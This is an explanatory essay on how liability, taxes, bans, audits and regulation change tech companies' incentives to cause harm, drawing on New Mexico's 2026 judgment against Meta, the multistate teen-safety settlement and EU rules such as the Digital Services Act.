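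A company could give the power to block launches to someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth, and agree on limits for harm before anyone sees the test results. The chief executive could still overrule that person, but only in writing and with reasons. That record would make it easier to tell later whether the company had overlooked a harm or accepted it.

Counting harm in launch decisions could make a company too cautious. People with a veto may get the blame for a harmful launch but little credit for a useful one, and stricter fraud checks would block some honest small businesses. The company should therefore count wrongly blocked advertisers and losses from delays alongside the harm it prevents.

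### Which harms profit can cover

Google had a financial reason to show fewer advertisements, because it lost money when users stopped clicking. A company can reduce such harms, as well as faults that drive customers away or anger large clients, by measuring its own profit over a longer period. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because these scams might upset advertisers and reduce revenue.

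Ordinary fraud victims have much less influence on profit. If someone loses $28,000 to a scam advertised on a platform, the platform loses at most that person's future business, and many victims keep using it. Harm to victims' families, or to an honest adviser whose face appears in a fake advertisement, affects revenue even less.

If Meta were liable for its users' scam losses, each scam it prevented would save it money, so it would have a financial reason to use a value of k above zero. The company calculated that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. It separately estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue ($7.9 billion at 2024 levels). Liability would not necessarily make verification profitable, since Meta's tests suggested that verification prevents well under half of scam advertisements.

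## Making companies pay for harm through courts and regulation

Liability motivates a company to prevent harm only in proportion to its chance of having to pay. Suppose a feature earns a company $1 million and costs other people $3 million. If the company were certain to have to compensate them, it would lose $2 million and would not launch the feature. If it has only a 20% chance of paying, its expected liability is $0.6 million (0.2 × $3 million). That leaves an expected profit of $0.4 million, so the company launches the feature.

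### How large damages would have to be

If a company pays damages D with probability q, its expected liability is q × D. For this to match the full harm H, the damages have to be

D = H / q

In the example, that is five times the harm, or $15 million. Any damages above $5 million would stop this feature, since it earns only $1 million, a fifth of that. But a company facing damages of $6 million would still launch a feature that did the same harm and earned $1.5 million, because a fifth of $6 million is only $1.2 million. In effect, the law puts a price k = q × D / H on each dollar of harm. When damages only equal the harm and q is 20%, that price is 20 cents.

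Companies can also lower q, the chance of having to pay, instead of reducing the harm. If spending $100,000 to make the harm harder to prove cut that chance from 20% to 10%, it would save the company $300,000 and do nothing for the victims. Internal research raises q because plaintiffs can use it in court. A company that sees this happen to a competitor may decide it is safer not to study its users at all.

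Full liability can also stop useful features, because courts make companies pay for harm to outsiders but rarely reward them for benefits. Suppose the feature also gave users $2.5 million of benefits that the company couldn't charge for. Those benefits plus the company's profit would exceed the harm by $0.5 million, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would still drop the feature.

### Taxes, rules and audits

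Lawmakers can change a company's calculation in other ways. The table compares these options for the original feature and for a second feature that causes the same harm but earns $4 million, which is more than the dollar value of the harm.

| Policy | Earns $1m, costs others $3m | Earns $4m, costs others $3m |
|---|---|---|
| Damages equal to the harm, 20% chance of paying | Launch | Launch |
| Damages of five times the harm, 20% chance of paying | No launch | Launch |
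| Tax equal to the harm | No launch | Launch |
| Tax on the quarter of the harm that a regulator can document | Launch | Launch |
| Ban | No launch | No launch |
| Damages equal to the harm, with audits that raise the chance of paying to 40% | No launch | Launch |

A tax works well if someone can measure the harm as it happens, which is easier for a chimney's emissions than for a teenager's lost sleep. A ban needs no such measurement, and inspectors can easily check compliance, but it treats a feature that does little harm the same as one that does a lot. A company can also obey a ban on one feature and try to make up the lost usage elsewhere, because its objective hasn't changed. Audits make harm easier to detect, but they change the company's decision only if a penalty follows.

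### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two parts. The outcomes of both parts are in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued on 6 August.

In the first part, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its apps. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the apps because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the highest penalty, $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

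A total like this depends heavily on what the law counts as a violation. In a separate New Mexico case about the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data, another jury found about 43 million violations. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state was at first due $220 billion. In October 2026 a judge cut this to $25 billion, or about $580 per violation, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta will appeal. The sum is more than 60 times the jury penalty in the case about children, though it would be hard to argue that the harm was 60 times as great.

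In the second part of the children's case, Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Much of the evidence came from Meta's own staff. A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. In August 2022, Meta researchers reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. A June 2023 presentation described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as driven especially by engagement.

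Meta's recommendations of people to follow did more direct harm. When an adult follows children's accounts, a system that predicts engagement will suggest more of them. In June 2019 Meta's staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who seek out children to abuse them) were teenagers. The next year an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. The predictions may have been accurate, since these adults did want to find children.

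Meta argued that a court may order a polluting factory to stop polluting and clean up, but may not close the factory or redesign its products. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating Meta's apps as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The harm spread beyond Meta's users to their families, and to schools, hospitals and the police.

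The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the nuisance. Of this, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge allowed five years. He also reduced the amount because other social media companies share the blame, and refused to include money for new clinics.

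Together, the penalty and the fund come to $942 million. Meta (2026) forecast expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for the year in its second-quarter results, so the total is about two days' spending. But New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people, and judgments of the same size per resident in every state would add up to most of a year's spending.

### Whether social media caused the harm

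The evidence on causation is weaker for mental health than for exploitation. The state's expert Zachary Ward used published research and a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils to estimate that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would be well without social media. His analysis adjusted for other causes recorded in the survey, but it could not account for causes the survey left out or show whether the unhappiness came before the social media use. Ward's figures also cover social media as a whole, while Meta was the only defendant.

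Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought this standard was too narrow. He weighed the studies together with testimony from doctors and teachers, and found that Meta's apps were a substantial contributing cause. Under New Mexico law, a cause doesn't have to be the only one, and a defendant can't avoid liability on the grounds that its victims were already vulnerable. The experiments on feeds described earlier can't settle the dispute because they hardly studied teenagers.

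Unlike scientists, judges can't wait for better evidence before they decide. Even so, the finding that Meta contributed to harm gives a company little information about how much harm a particular feature did. A court needs an estimate of that harm to set damages at the right level, and a company needs one to know what to change.

Critics can also point to evidence that other companies did as much or more. In a 2024 national survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. New Mexico's own representative testified that criminals who commit sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate pictures, mainly use Snapchat. The judge answered that school staff had named Instagram as their biggest problem, and that other companies' conduct didn't excuse Meta's.

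Causation is also the main issue in a single user's case in Los Angeles. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and YouTube said it would also appeal. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to one app.

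By the formula above, an award of twice the harm matches the full cost only if half the people harmed in this way win similar awards. Few will, because each has to pay for a long case and prove what caused their own illness. That is a good reason for states to sue on behalf of everyone, as New Mexico did.

### What the judge refused to order

Biedscheid's order lasts five years and covers Facebook and Instagram. For users under 18, he told Meta to:

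- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, apart from messages from people they know and urgent alerts
- hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit use to 90 hours a month across the two apps
- never recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to, or let those adults message them
- prevent romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots

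The monthly limit works out to three hours a day. According to evidence at the trial, the top 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spent nearly five hours a day on that app alone, so the limit would affect the heaviest users but not most others.

The state had also wanted changes to infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay and the recommendation algorithms. The judge agreed that these features, combined with like counts, encourage addictive or problematic use, but he refused to restrict them, for two main reasons.

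Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Judge Biedscheid decided that it didn't protect Meta from the lawsuit, because the state objected to the design of the apps and not to particular posts. But infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations determine how people see posts, so an order to change them would probably conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Notifications and like counts have less to do with content, so he was willing to restrict them.

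His second reason was competition. The whole industry uses these features, but only Meta was in court, and he thought restrictions on Meta alone could unreasonably damage its business. He said rules for the industry should come from legislators or government agencies.

The judge also found the state's proposals for the algorithms too vague to enforce, and compared them to putting the factory in receivership, where an outsider takes over its management. A limit on a measured quantity, such as how often the system recommends children to adults, avoids the vagueness of a request "to make the algorithm safer", and he set that limit at zero. Meta must obey some new constraints, but it can continue to rank posts by predicted engagement. If it loses users' time at night, its models will still rank highly the posts that win that time back in the evening.

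Lohmann (2026), in *New Mexico Attorney General lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, reported the day after the judgment that Meta would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take months or even years. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment.

### Free speech and the design of a feed

Meta's free speech objection deserves more attention than companies' complaints about regulation usually get. Any feed has to put some posts above others, and a government that could dictate the order could hide criticism of itself. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them can be protected expression.

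The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A company that shows a post because a model predicts a 4% chance of a comment is not obviously expressing an opinion. But *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one of the decisions Biedscheid relied on, held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expressive activity. That reasoning creates a problem for plaintiffs, because TikTok can then claim First Amendment protection for the same recommendations.

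Rules that apply whatever the posts are about, such as quiet hours for notifications, carry much less risk of censorship than a rule telling Meta to demote "harmful" posts, which would require someone in government to define "harmful". Meta has warned more broadly that both the New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts threaten free speech, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. That argument is weak for the New Mexico verdict, because the jury penalized Meta for misleading people about safety.

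### The settlement and the problem of rivals

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, representing four territories or districts and every state except Florida and New Mexico. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. Meta's own announcement (Meta, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

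Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. If the instalments are equal and the interest rate is 5%, the guaranteed part is worth about $9.8 billion today, close to the $10 billion charge the company expected to record.

The settlement includes some changes that Biedscheid thought he couldn't impose.

| | New Mexico judgment | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent allows more |
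| Night | No push notifications, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Most of both apps blocked by default, midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Personalised feed | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised ranking, and parents can require it |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms |
| Checks | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor reports to the states each year for five years |

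A settlement can include terms that a court might have no power to order, and settling let Meta avoid the rest of the trial. But most of the changes to the feed itself are optional, so a teenager who finds it hard to stop scrolling has to choose the duller feed or have a parent who insists on it. Critics quoted by Bansal and Hendrix object that the settlement relies too much on parents and does nothing about infinite scroll. These objections are fair, though the default time limit and night block don't require a parent to do anything.

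The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, thinks the states will have to keep the reports confidential. If so, the audits will make it more likely that the states catch Meta breaking the agreement and make it pay, but they will be little help to a family that wants to sue. Individuals and school districts can still bring their own cases.

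The conditional money reflects Biedscheid's worry that teenagers restricted on one app would move to another. If a limit cut teenagers' time on Meta's apps by an hour a day and they spent 40 minutes of that hour on TikTok, Meta would lose an hour of advertising, but the teenagers would gain only 20 minutes away from a screen. If every large app had the same limit, more of the hour would go to sleep or friends, and Meta wouldn't lose users to its rivals. Meta says that teenagers do switch apps in this way. It has an interest in saying so, but the judge predicted the same about strict age checks.

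Under the settlement, Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and each pay a matching sum. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the rivals. If the rivals agree, the rules for teenagers would tighten to one hour a day per app, with a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The states therefore have a strong reason to pursue the other companies, which have almost no reason to volunteer because they would pay billions of dollars and lose users. It is also hard to tell how much Meta wants them to join, because Meta would then owe more money and face stricter limits.

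A law could apply to every company at once without waiting for this bargain. In *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice asks them to require age verification and update consumer protection law.

### European duties that apply before anyone sues

The European Union's Digital Services Act already puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to children. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The companies then have to reduce the risks, if necessary by changing their recommendation systems. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, pay for an independent audit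 every year and publish the results with confidential details removed.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, only has to show that a company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, not that a feature made a particular person ill. This avoids much of the argument about causation that arose in New Mexico. But it also means that a company can be fined without anyone establishing how much harm it did, and companies may produce long risk assessments that change nothing.

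The TikTok case tests how far the duties apply to a product's design. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and two years later announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the act. It thought TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night, and that users could too easily dismiss its reminders to take a break. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations.

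These are almost the same features that Biedscheid left alone. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings and has the right to answer them before the Commission makes a final decision. It faces a maximum fine of 6% of turnover, the same as Meta faces over scam advertisements.

The competitive problem is smaller than in the United States because every very large platform has the same duties, though the Commission still investigates companies one at a time. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges and a lack of openness about advertisements and data. No part of the fine was for failing to reduce a systemic risk, so companies have little experience for estimating q.

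The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Companies can also be liable for faults that they introduce later through updates.

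This would help someone injured by a driverless car whose software had no suitable category for what was ahead. It would also help someone with a medically recognised psychological illness, if they could link it to a defect in a chatbot. But many harms from bad objectives fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not financial loss or discrimination that occurs without one of these. Someone who lost savings to a scam advertisement, or a patient denied extra care because of a biased model, would need to rely on another law. The directive also does not count information as a product, so a court would have to separate the design of a feed from the posts in it, as the New Mexico court did.

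### Small companies and weak enforcement

Rules that a large company can easily afford may drive a small one out of business. If age checks, risk assessments and an audit cost $5 million a year, Meta would hardly notice, but a forum with 20 employees would have to close. Strict rules can then protect big companies from competition, which may be one reason these companies sometimes ask for regulation. The EU reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for very large platforms and exempting most small businesses from others. As a result, a small but dangerous service gets less scrutiny.

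Raising damages above what a company can pay does not deter it further. If a company has only $1 million, a 20% chance of having to pay damages gives it an expected loss of at most $200,000, whether the court awards $3 million or $15 million. For services run by such companies, basic safety rules or compulsory insurance may work better than the threat of a lawsuit.

Even a large company can apply limits for teenagers only if it knows which users are teenagers. Judge Biedscheid thought that Meta could identify most users near 18 from their activity or documents, but 13-year-olds often have neither. A 1998 federal law also restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, including data that would help Meta recognise them. He therefore adopted Meta's own proposals on age, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Torrez called the judge's reading of federal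 law a "misapplication", according to Lohmann.

A company can also threaten to leave a jurisdiction. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) describes a filing in which Meta said it would have to withdraw from the state if the court ordered age verification. This threat is more credible against a small state than against 48 states or the EU.

New Mexico also has to find out whether Meta obeys the order. The state asked for an independent monitor, but the judge refused, mainly because the state hadn't said clearly what the monitor would measure. Meta will report on its own compliance, and the state can return to court if it finds a violation. The order includes some numbers the state can check, such as the 90 hours and a 48-hour deadline for a person to review reports of child sexual exploitation. Researchers may find out more, because Meta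 must keep its data library open to them, and university boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies.
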